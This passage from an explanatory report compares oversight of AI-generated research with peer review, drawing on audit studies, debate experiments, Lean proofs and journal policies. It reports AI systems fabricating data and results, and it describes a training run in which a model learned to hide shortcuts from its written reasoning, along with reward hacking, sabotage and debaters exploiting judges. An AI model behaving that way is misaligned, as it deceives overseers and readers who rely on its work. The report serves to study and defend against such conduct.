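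Researchers could measure this weakness by deleting or changing entries in accurate logs and seeing how far the catch rate falls. Until someone does, the 78.3% in Luo's experiment applies only to complete, accurate logs.

### Records that are too long to read

Reading records takes far more time than reading a paper. According to Ioannidis, Carlisle spent an average of three hours on each of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet, or about 460 hours in total. One trial took him more than 24 hours. An AI system's code alone can be tens of thousands of lines long.

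Queen and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could make such records usable. They planted errors in a paper about their system's work on protein mutations and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and code. The other four also had the full record and the AI auditor, which could search that record and answer questions.

| | Paper and code | With the record and an AI auditor |
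|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The gap is large, but the groups were tiny, and the second group had both more evidence and more help, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real errors that nobody had planted, and others may have been false alarms. The AI auditor also made mistakes. In one session it reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. Still, the first group's results suggest that releasing code helps little if reviewers have only an hour to read it.

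How the record is organised also matters. Queen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the records of two other AI agents, and the auditors did worse. In one report, the researchers had raised the stated share of stars with a certain type of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted gave only the location of the file with the true number. In another report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Queen and colleagues developed DiscoveryAgent themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

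Even full records and AI help may not be enough for a reviewer to catch deliberate faults in research. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues' *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people with full records and AI help carried out 104 audits and had 90 minutes for each. They did little better than chance at telling deliberately faulty research from sound work, with an AUC of 0.59. The best AI auditors reached about 0.74.

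AI auditors can read everything several times, however long it is, but they still miss some faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a test on 81 pieces of scientific code that had failed their benchmark's checks. Two AI models each read every piece eight times, along with a description of what it should do. In one version of the test, all 16 readings missed seven of the pieces, and in the other, they missed 19. For most of these, two raters judged that the description did not settle whether the code was right. More readings would not have helped much with these, but a scientist who knew what the code was meant to calculate might have found the error.

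## Where does the comparison between peer review and AI oversight hold, and where does it fail?

The argument for expecting peer review's failures to recur in the oversight of AI research has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts who see only a finished piece of research miss many plausible fabrications.
2. People often judge AI research from the finished product.
3. AI research looks at least as plausible as fabricated human research, and AI systems can produce far more of it.
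4. Therefore, people who judge AI research from the finished product will miss many fabrications.

### How well the argument holds up

There is good evidence that experts miss plausible fabrications, but it covers only a few kinds of fault. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial noticed about 30% of the major errors, and reviewers who looked at AI-altered blots and tumour photographs did no better than chance. Neither test used invented graphs or tables, which matter more in AI-written papers. Experts may do even worse with those, since there is nothing to inspect in a plausible number. However, some AI mistakes may be easy to spot, because a system that copies a value from the wrong file hasn't chosen it to look right, as a human fabricator would. The closest thing to a direct test used AI reviewers, which raised concerns about 13.8% of the mismatches in papers from the Agents4Science conference.

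Journal reviewers and readers usually have to judge AI research from the finished product. The company that runs the system has the full record but may not share it. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI published AI-written results on open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems and note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

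AI systems can produce research in large volumes. FARS finished a paper every 2.3 hours, and the OpenAI results took about three hours of computing each, according to Leech and colleagues. More papers may not mean more fabrications, because newer models may fabricate less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

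If N is the number of papers, p the share that are faulty and s the catch rate, then

faulty papers missed = N·p·(1 − s)

Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, 4% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 30% of the faulty ones. They miss 28. If AI raises the number of papers to 10,000 and lowers the faulty share to 1%, reviewers with the same catch rate miss 70. A reader who relies on a single paper is better off, but there are more faulty papers that others may build on. The catch rate may also fall, since people searching for rare faults tend to miss more of them.

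So the conclusion is sound for anyone who sees only the finished product, as long as "many" means a large number of papers and not necessarily a large share. An AI developer can avoid some of the problem by looking at more than that product.

### What a developer can do that a journal can't

Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid, assume authors are honest, and cannot force anyone to produce evidence. When Miyakawa asked authors for raw data, about half withdrew their manuscripts. By contrast, a developer can record every command an AI system runs without the system's consent.

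A developer can also go back to an earlier point in a project, change one file and rerun the system from there. If the system reports the same result after the developer removes the dataset, the result didn't come from the data. Nobody can do this with a human researcher, who remembers the first attempt and would notice that the dataset was missing.

AI systems are also easier than human authors to test on cases with known answers. If a system invents data in 5% of the tasks where a file is missing, a developer who gives it 60 such tasks has a 95% chance of seeing at least one invention (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A journal could not test an author 60 times before reading a manuscript. The test is informative only if the system behaves the same way in real work, and it may not if it can detect that it is being tested.

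A referee who suspects fraud has to weigh the harm of a false accusation, while an overseer can ask an AI system to justify every number in a paper without offending anyone. But the system's answers may themselves be invented, so the overseer needs to check them against the record of the research.

Finally, a developer who finds that an AI system invents data can change its instructions or training and correct every copy at once, whereas a journal that catches a fabricator can ban only one person. Even changing the instructions can help, as Yang and colleagues found when they removed the pressure to finish. Many people blame human fraud on the pressure to publish, but nobody can test this by rerunning a scientist's career without that pressure. Researchers are also trying to predict how training will affect AI systems' behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026),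 written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common.

Only whoever runs the system has these advantages. A journal, regulator or customer who receives only the paper is in the same position as a peer reviewer. The developer is best able to check the research but is less independent than a peer reviewer, because it has a commercial interest in the system looking reliable. A reviewer normally gains nothing if a stranger's paper is accepted.

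### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Several copies of one AI model may catch few more errors than a single copy, since they may all overlook the same ones. Models from different companies may also miss some of the same errors, because they are trained on much of the same literature.

There is some evidence of this in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. One problem concerned a black hole in four dimensions, but the most relevant published paper dealt with five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which come from different companies, both used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Without web access, both models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. If one of these models had reviewed another's solution, it might well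 have approved the mistake.

The stronger agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved this problem, so a better checker would have caught the mistake. But no other agent in the study could have corrected the best one, Astra with web access. It solved 49 problems, and none of the others solved the one it missed. That problem was unusual because solving it meant bending the terms of the question, so it is weak evidence of how often all the models would fail together.

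A peer reviewer is roughly the author's equal, but Astra's score suggests that an overseer of AI research may have to judge work she couldn't have done herself. A typical problem in the collection would take a world expert up to a day or so, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50.

### Training for approval

Journals reward work that reviewers like, which may tempt some authors to fabricate. But an author writes relatively few papers and learns slowly from journals' decisions. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI models, has a model attempt a great many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the score depends on how the finished work looks, the model gets the same reward for a convincing fabrication as for a real result.

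Training could reward a model more for inventing results than for honest work. Suppose, for illustration, that honest experiments give an exciting result 30% of the time, and that a grader approves 80% of papers with exciting results and 20% of the rest. Honest work then wins approval 38% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). Suppose also that a model always invents an exciting result, and that the grader detects and rejects 30% of these inventions and treats the rest as real. The model wins approval 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). Training would favour invention unless the grader caught more than 52.5% of inventions.

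A penalty for getting caught would discourage fabrication, but it can also teach a model to hide what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem in a Gemini training run at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a task. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

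*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more details from Google's full safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in its reasoning. An overseer who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled.

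This was one small run, and Google did not use it to build a released model. In a similar run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on its reasoning probably caused the change. Logs can therefore mislead reviewers, as papers can. A model's reasoning is a valuable part of the research record, but it becomes less reliable if developers train the model to make that reasoning look good.

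Google could detect the change because it examined the solutions separately from the reasoning. A journal has no comparable way to find out whether authors are committing less fraud or hiding it better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some claims can be checked without judging how they look, and mathematics has the best method for this. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. An author states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, and a reader who distrusts the author can run the same check herself.

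In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. It says, roughly, that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. The models produced the proof on the 18th and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). OpenAI published both versions, so mathematicians can check the Lean proof and rely on the theorem without trusting the company or knowing how its model works. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of AI proofs, but checking a proof with Lean's kernel gives better evidence than the company's assurance.

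People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints, like the numbers from 0 to 1.)

| Formal version | What it says | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
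| Faithful | If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Yes |
| Missing condition | There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Not if K is empty |
| Reversed order | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, but only because x can equal y |

Lean would reject any proof of the version with the missing condition, because that version is false. It would accept a proof of the reversed version, which is true but has nothing to do with maximums. If someone added this result to a shared library under the original theorem's name, other people might cite a triviality as a deep result.

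Checking a theorem's statement is far less work than checking its proof. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites a joint statement from November 2026 about a Lean proof 17 million lines long. No reviewer could read that much, but if the kernel accepts the proof, readers can concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses.

AI can also help check whether a Lean statement matches the original. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original. It first deletes any comments the AI author left in the code, so that they can't mislead the AI judge. Deleting them is sensible, but a judge that shares the author's misunderstanding of a definition could still approve a bad translation.

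Lean also doesn't check everything a mathematician ordinarily would. It accepts any valid proof of a statement, so the formal proof may follow a different route from the written one, as *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out. A theorem can therefore be formally proved while the written proof contains a mistake, similar to the mismatches between papers and code in AI-written research. Lean doesn't check credit either, so it can't catch the kind of uncited borrowing a mathematician describes in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

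A formal proof also does not verify what a company says about it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper and Lean proof that OpenAI later published support a narrower claim than the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

Many AI proofs have no Lean version. Only 42% of the results Leech and colleagues counted came with a complete one, and when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI also warned that some results without Lean versions could have problems, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Somebody has to read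 those proofs, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* acknowledges that the correctness of such research-level arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

### Code and laboratory results

Computational research has no equivalent of the kernel, but an overseer can rerun the code. A rerun shows whether the reported numbers came from the program, but not whether the program carried out the experiment. The Agents4Science paper whose code added random noise to 0.85 would have passed a simple rerun, because it would have produced a success rate of about 85% every time. To catch this, someone has to read the code or try it on data where the right answer is known.

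Checking a laboratory result requires a new experiment, which may take months and can be hard to interpret. If a second laboratory fails to find that a drug lowers a protein, the original researcher may have invented the result, or the two laboratories may have used different cells. Neither a signed image nor an AI system's log of its instructions to the equipment can prove that the right sample was in the tube.

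Most of the evidence on fabricated figures comes from biology and medicine, so the comparison with peer review is closest for AI-generated research in those fields. It is weakest for formal mathematics, where a reader can check a proof without trusting its author. The comparison can also fit some parts of a project better than others. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only late in the research, after constructing a theory and deciding what question to ask of it. An overseer who can check the calculation perfectly still has to judge whether it was the right one to do.

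### Right answers marked wrong

Most studies of peer review are about faults that experts miss, but *TheoPhysEval* shows that experts also reject good work. The physicists who contributed its 50 problems also supplied the answers, and the researchers converted the questions so that each answer was a number or set of numbers that an agent couldn't easily guess. Astra at first appeared to have missed several problems besides the one it finally got wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

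Such false alarms become a larger share of all alarms as the agent improves. Suppose the expert is wrong on 6% of problems and the agent on 2%, and that their errors are independent and never match. They would disagree on 7.9% of problems, and the agent would be wrong in only about a quarter of those. An overseer who always sided with the expert would reject about three correct answers for every wrong one. If a developer used these verdicts in training, the agent would lose reward for correct answers and might learn to imitate the expert's mistakes.

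The experts looked again because their answers differed from the agent's. If an agent makes the same mistake as the expert, their answers match and nobody has a reason to check either answer.

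## How should AI-generated research be overseen, given this evidence?

Checking a paper closely takes hours, and AI systems can write papers faster than people can check them. Overseers therefore have to learn as much as possible from the few papers they check, which is much easier with good records of how the AI system made each one.

### Records that the author can't edit

An AI system's paper and notes may both leave out discarded runs or a swapped dataset, so the record of the work should come from the software that runs the AI. For example, every command could pass through a separate program that saves the command, its output and a timestamp to storage the AI can't change. The program could also save a hash of each data file, so that an auditor can tell whether the file changed later. The developer has to restrict the AI's internet access so that it can't do unrecorded work on another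 computer.

Some research systems already save much of this. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes one that uses 23 specialised agents to turn a hypothesis into a draft paper. The system saves checkpoints, the messages between agents and a running account of spending, partly because a failure several hours into a run is hard to diagnose without them. In its stricter modes, a run counts as successful only if certain files exist. Abdelmoneum and colleagues stress that such checks can't certify that the science is correct, since a results file can come from the wrong experiment.

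In the October 2026 version of their audit study, Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code for research by AI scientist systems. They acknowledge that storage costs and proprietary systems are practical obstacles. Protecting trade secrets is probably the harder problem, because a detailed log may reveal how a company's system works. The company could let an outside auditor read the logs on the company's computers, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

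### Auditing a random sample

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers and 50 of them are fabricated. The table compares reviewers who read all 1,000 papers with an auditor who checks a random 100 against their records.

| | Papers checked | Fabricated papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, papers only | 1,000 | 19 | 366 | 5% |
| Auditor, with records | 100 | 4 | 28 or 29 | 12% |

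The rates behind this table come from two different tasks, neither of which was spotting fabricated papers. The reviewers' catch rate and false-alarm rate, both 38.5%, come from the experiment with AI-altered blots and tumour photographs. The auditor's rates, 78.3% and 30.0%, come from an earlier version of the study by Luo and colleagues, in which an AI model looked for flaws in the methods of machine learning projects. The 5% share of fabricated papers is invented. The example therefore illustrates how audits work, but it can't be used to predict how well one would do.

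The reviewers' flags don't help find fabricated papers, because 5% of the papers they flag are fabricated, the same share as among all the papers. The auditor does better, but about seven in eight of the papers it flags are sound. The total number of flags is also little help in telling whether a sample contains fabricated papers. The auditor would flag about 30 papers in a sample of 100 sound ones, and it flags about 32 in this sample, a difference that could easily be chance. So somebody has to check each flagged paper again, more closely. At three hours each, the average time Carlisle spent on a clinical trial with a spreadsheet, 32 papers would take nearly 100 hours.

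If a share *p* of the papers are fabricated and the auditor's catch rate is *s*, each audited paper has a chance *p·s* of being both fabricated and flagged. The chance of flagging at least one fabricated paper in an audit of *n* is

1 − (1 − p·s)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.783)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Yet about 46 of the 50 fabricated papers go undetected, 45 because nobody audited them and one because the auditor missed it. The audit is still worth doing because the same system wrote all 1,000 papers. One confirmed fabrication shows that the system sometimes fabricates, so the developer has reason to stop releasing its papers, look for the cause and recheck the 900 that weren't audited. If 1,000 unrelated people had written the papers, catching one of them would reveal much less about the rest.

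Audits have to be larger when fabrication is rarer:

| Share of papers fabricated | Audits needed for a 95% chance of flagging at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 37 |
| 5% | about 75 |
| 1% | about 380 |
| 0.1% | about 3,800 |

Random audits leave most of the bad papers in circulation, which is the strongest objection to them. An overseer can reduce the harm by also auditing any paper that looks suspicious or that many people will rely on. She should keep these results separate from the random sample, which is the only part that gives a fair estimate of how often the system fabricates. She should choose the random sample after the system has finished the papers, so that neither the system nor its developer can take extra care over the ones she will check.

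A developer could use audit results in training as well. In the earlier example of training for approval, honest work won approval 38% of the time and invented results 56%. Auditing a tenth of the papers at a 78.3% catch rate would expose 7.8% of the inventions. If each exposure cost the model its approval and a further penalty *F*, invention would stop paying when

0.56 × (1 − 0.078) − 0.078·F < 0.38

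which requires a penalty worth about 1.7 approvals. But the penalty in Google's training run taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, and a penalty for fabrication might similarly teach a model to fabricate in ways that auditors miss. The developer should therefore keep some audits out of training and use them only for measurement.

An auditor may also miss faults that nobody has told it to look for. Luo and colleagues gave their auditor detection rules for each type of fault, and caution that it may not generalise to new types. The published version of their study adds a fifth type, dataset fabrication, which covers any undisclosed replacement, alteration or trimming of the intended data. In that version, the auditor's overall accuracy was 53.7% given the paper alone and 81.5% with the records.

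### Testing the auditors

An audit that finds no faults is reassuring only if the auditors usually catch the faults that exist. Airports face the same problem with baggage screening, so they use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An overseer of AI research could copy some finished projects, plant a fault in each copy and its records, and mix the copies in with the papers awaiting audit. She might, for instance, replace a dataset with synthetic data or delete failed runs.

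If the auditors catch 39 of 50 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 78%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 260 planted faults. The overseer also needs projects already verified as sound, to measure the false-alarm rate. Planted faults also help human auditors, who tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

Auditors will spend many hours on these fakes, and one could be published by mistake. Someone outside the audit team should keep a list of the fakes and remove them before any papers are released. The more serious objection is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for Nguyen and Bagci's AI auditor, so a catch rate measured this way is probably too high.

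Two auditors who work separately can compare their lists to estimate how many faults they both missed, without planting any faults. Suppose the first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second auditor found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second auditor also found 60% of all the faults, there are about 40 in total. Together the two found 36 (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. But if both tend to overlook the same faults, their lists will overlap more than they would otherwise, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

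### Independent reviewers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist as a system that writes a paper and then "performs its own peer review". Self-review may help a system improve its drafts, but it is weak evidence that a paper is sound, since the reviewer may share the writer's mistakes. While building their own system, Abdelmoneum and colleagues noticed that when the agents working on theory and those running experiments shared too much information early on, they picked up each other's blind spots. The two groups now exchange information only at set points. This observation was not tested in a controlled experiment, but it fits the other evidence that similar checkers make similar mistakes.

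Liu and colleagues propose that conferences not treat several agents that share a model or training data as independent confirmation. Planting faults and counting how many two checkers both miss can show how independent they are. If each misses 22% of the faults and their misses are unrelated, about 5% of the faults will get past both. If 20% get past both, the second checker adds almost nothing.

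Using a different model is not enough if the reviewer has a reason to approve the work, as the editors had when they accepted one another's papers. An outside body should choose which papers to audit and pay the auditors the same whatever they find. The developer would give up some control and confidentiality, and the best available outside model may be weaker than the one that did the research. A second copy of the stronger model might catch more faults in total but miss the kinds it tends to make. An overseer could use both the outside model and the second copy where the stakes justify the expense, and have a person look into every disagreement.

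### Repeating important claims

An audit checks whether a paper matches its records, but a determined fabricator may be able to invent matching records. In an independent replication, a second team or AI system tests the claim itself. It receives a description of the claim and the method, but not the original code, and obtains its own data. Rerunning the original code takes less work, but it would reproduce any bugs.

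Replicating every claim would cost too much. A simple rule is to replicate a claim when the chance that it is false, multiplied by the loss from relying on it if it is, exceeds the cost of replication. Suppose a replication costs $3,000 and relying on a fabricated result would waste $100,000. If 5% of papers are fabricated, the expected loss is $5,000 and replication is worthwhile. Among papers that pass the audit described above, only 1.6% are fabricated, so the expected loss falls to $1,600, less than the replication costs. If a drug trial depended on the result and $1 million was at stake, the expected loss would be about $16,000 even after the audit. These amounts are invented, and the calculation understates the value of replication because results that look sound can be false without being fabricated.

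Liu and colleagues suggest paying for replication through a market. Researchers would list their most consequential claims along with feasible tests, and other people would earn rewards for reproducing a claim, refuting it or documenting a correction. They also propose a separate forecasting market to help decide which claims to test, citing a 2015 study by Dreber and colleagues in which prediction markets gave useful information about which results would replicate. They want any pilot to check whether minor claims that are easy to test crowd out harder questions.

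A failed replication may be hard to interpret, particularly in a laboratory science. A successful one is less convincing if the system replicating the work runs on the same model as the original system, since both may have misread the method in the same way.

### AI critics, debate and breaking up claims

All of these checks need someone who can understand the work, and AI-generated research may become too difficult for any available expert. Scalable-oversight researchers are developing ways for AI to help people judge such research.

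An AI critic reads a paper and its records, lists possible faults and points to the evidence for each. This helps reviewers because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. People with such help and the full record found far more planted errors in the small trial by Queen and colleagues. However, auditors with similar help did little better than chance at detecting deliberate sabotage.

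A critic can also mislead people who have learned to rely on it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two experiments with human judges, concludes that it is hard to usefully help people who can see answers from an AI they know is usually right. If they accept its answers by default, they will approve its mistakes too. An overseer could ask people to write down their own view before seeing the critic's, though this takes longer.

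In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In a debate over a research paper, one model would defend the paper's claim and the other would attack it, for example by pointing to an unreported run in the log. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for weaknesses.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, who judged questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life". The judges picked one of two statements and then, in the main experiment, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which took three turns of up to 100 words. The judges then chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued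 for one statement, which could be the false one, and answered the judge's questions. The researchers also gave the task to AI judges weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People in groups | Debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

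Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant, but guessing would score 50%, so they ended up only slightly better than chance. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with so few people the true final score could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. The consultancy group began with fewer wrong answers to correct, and its final score was close enough to the debate group's that chance could explain the gap. The experiment is decent evidence that debate helps people correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it works better than a single adviser.

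AI judges showed no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2's improvement was significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance. Discussion among judges can also backfire. In panels of similar judges, minority judges who were right gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is another reason not to rely on a committee of identical models.

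Nobody in this experiment judged a research paper, and the debaters had no private evidence to quote. The lack of private evidence may matter, because earlier studies that Carro and colleagues cite found debate more helpful when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Debate suits research records because the models can read thousands of pages and the judge only has to look up the passages they quote.

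Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues found that this training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Another study, by Wells and colleagues, found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

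Breaking a claim into parts can make it easier to check. Suppose an AI-written paper reports that a drug lowers a protein by 40%. One checker could confirm that the blot images came from the right experiment, another that the code measured the bands properly, and a third that the code's output matched the reported 40%. None of them would need to understand the whole paper. FabScore works roughly this way, checking about 48 claims per paper.

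Even a small false-alarm rate adds up over that many parts. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound claims and its errors are independent, 38% of sound papers with 48 claims will get at least one false alarm. The conclusion may also not follow even if every part is true, so somebody still has to check how the parts fit together. A dishonest system could make this harder by dividing its argument so that the flaw is difficult to find. Researchers have proposed a debate procedure for such arguments, but Carro and colleagues describe that work as theoretical.

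### Why careful review has to pay

Reviewers may not use any of these methods if skimming is easier. In the model by Liu and colleagues, superficial reviews and papers designed to please reviewers reinforce each other. Authors could instead do exploratory work, which is riskier but worth more to science. In their numerical example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author, producing a paper designed to please reviewers subtracts 0.1, and producing an exploratory one subtracts 0.2.

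| | If reviewers are careful | If reviewers skim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance, crowd-pleasing paper | 45% | 65% |
| Chance of acceptance, exploratory paper | 65% | 45% |
| Author's gain, crowd-pleasing paper | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Author's gain, exploratory paper | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If *y* is the share of reviews that skim, the advantage of writing a crowd-pleasing paper is

−0.1 + 0.4y

which becomes positive once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. For reviewers, the advantage of skimming is

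−0.2 + 0.4x

where *x* is the share of authors who write crowd-pleasing papers. Skimming therefore pays once more than half of authors do so, because their papers add to the workload. When both shares are above these thresholds, they rise together, and when both are below, they fall together. In either case, the conference accepts 65% of papers in the end, so publication counts reveal nothing. But if a crowd-pleasing paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value of accepted work per submission is 0.39 instead of 0.65.

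Audits change what authors gain. Suppose every reviewer skims, but an outside body pays for careful assessment of a share *a* of the papers. A crowd-pleasing paper then earns 0.3 more than an exploratory one if nobody audits it and 0.1 less if somebody does. Exploratory work pays better on average when

0.3(1 − a) − 0.1a < 0

or when *a* exceeds 75%. Paying reviewers to be careful works from the other side, and in this example a reward above 0.2 per review is enough. Rewards need not be permanent. When 80% of authors and reviewers had bad habits, a reward of 0.3 led to a lasting recovery if it continued for 43 units of the model's time, which don't correspond to days or years. If it stopped earlier, the bad habits returned.

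These inputs are illustrative, and the 75% threshold depends heavily on them. In the example, careful reviewers still accept 45% of crowd-pleasing papers. If audits were strict enough to accept only 10%, the threshold would fall to 40%. The model also concerns low-value work, not fabrication specifically, so a journal can't use either threshold to decide how many AI papers to audit.

The model's implications for volume are more worrying. If an author can write two crowd-pleasing papers in the time it takes to write one exploratory paper, then under careful review the two papers gain 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory one. Careful review of every paper would then not be enough to make exploratory work the better choice. AI could increase output much more than twofold, so reviewers may need limits on submissions as well as better tools.

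Some reviewers already appear to be saving effort. The detection company Pangram analysed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21% as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). That estimate depends on the company's own detector, and an AI-written review isn't necessarily careless.

### What conferences and journals require

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers and said that rapid growth in submissions had begun to strain reviewing. Anyone with three or more papers must review at least six. The limit stops only extreme cases, but both rules address reviewing workload, which drives Liu's model.

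ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires every paper to include a statement on AI use, which must disclose whether AI generated synthetic datasets, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. The policy only recommends disclosing the use of AI to create or modify scientific figures. Authors are responsible for everything they submit, and a substantial falsehood produced by AI counts as an ethics violation that may lead to rejection without review. But ICLR encourages authors to submit code without requiring it, and reviewers don't have to look at it.

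The rules for reviewers are stricter in one respect, which is that they must write an initial report without AI. ICLR may compare this report with their final review. A substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation, and the penalties can include rejecting all of the reviewer's own papers.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that mathematics journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure of AI use. Disclosure takes little effort and helps reviewers decide where to look. But because authors supply it themselves, dishonest authors can avoid the extra scrutiny that honest ones attract.

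According to a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026), the preprint server arXiv bans authors for one year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI wrote, and a peer-reviewed venue must accept their later papers before arXiv will. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover AI messages, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. The policy also punishes only visible carelessness, so it misses people who fill in false numbers and leave no such message behind.

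Several Chinese journals announced tougher rules in October 2026. 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现*, reports that the history journal *Shilin* forbids using AI to generate, restore or colour images that serve as evidence, and requires authors to supply the originals on request. If references are invented, the engineering journal *Kexue Jishu yu Gongcheng* will refuse papers from everyone involved for three to five years, or permanently. Others reject any manuscript that AI has helped to write, even if it only polished the language. 钟 (2026), in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件*, reports that one of these, *Qingnian Xuebao*, concedes that detection tools can't identify all such papers, including ones it has already published.

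Some editors treat the results of detection software only as a reason to ask for more evidence. An editor at the journal *Keji Tongbao* told China Youth Daily (2026), in *AI让论文更好写*, that when doubts arise, the journal asks for raw data, images, analysis code and an explanation of how the authors used AI. According to IOP Publishing figures in the same article, the publisher's submissions rose by 55% in three years, while the share fit to send to reviewers fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. These figures imply that the number of papers sent to reviewers grew by only about 9%, while the number editors had to screen out before review more than doubled.

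The Agents4Science conference went further than most by checking the research as well as asking about it. Its *Paper Submissions* page lists the results of an AI agent's audit of each paper's submitted code, beside scores for how much of each research stage AI carried out. But authors may leave discarded runs out of the code they submit, so such an audit could still miss selective reporting.
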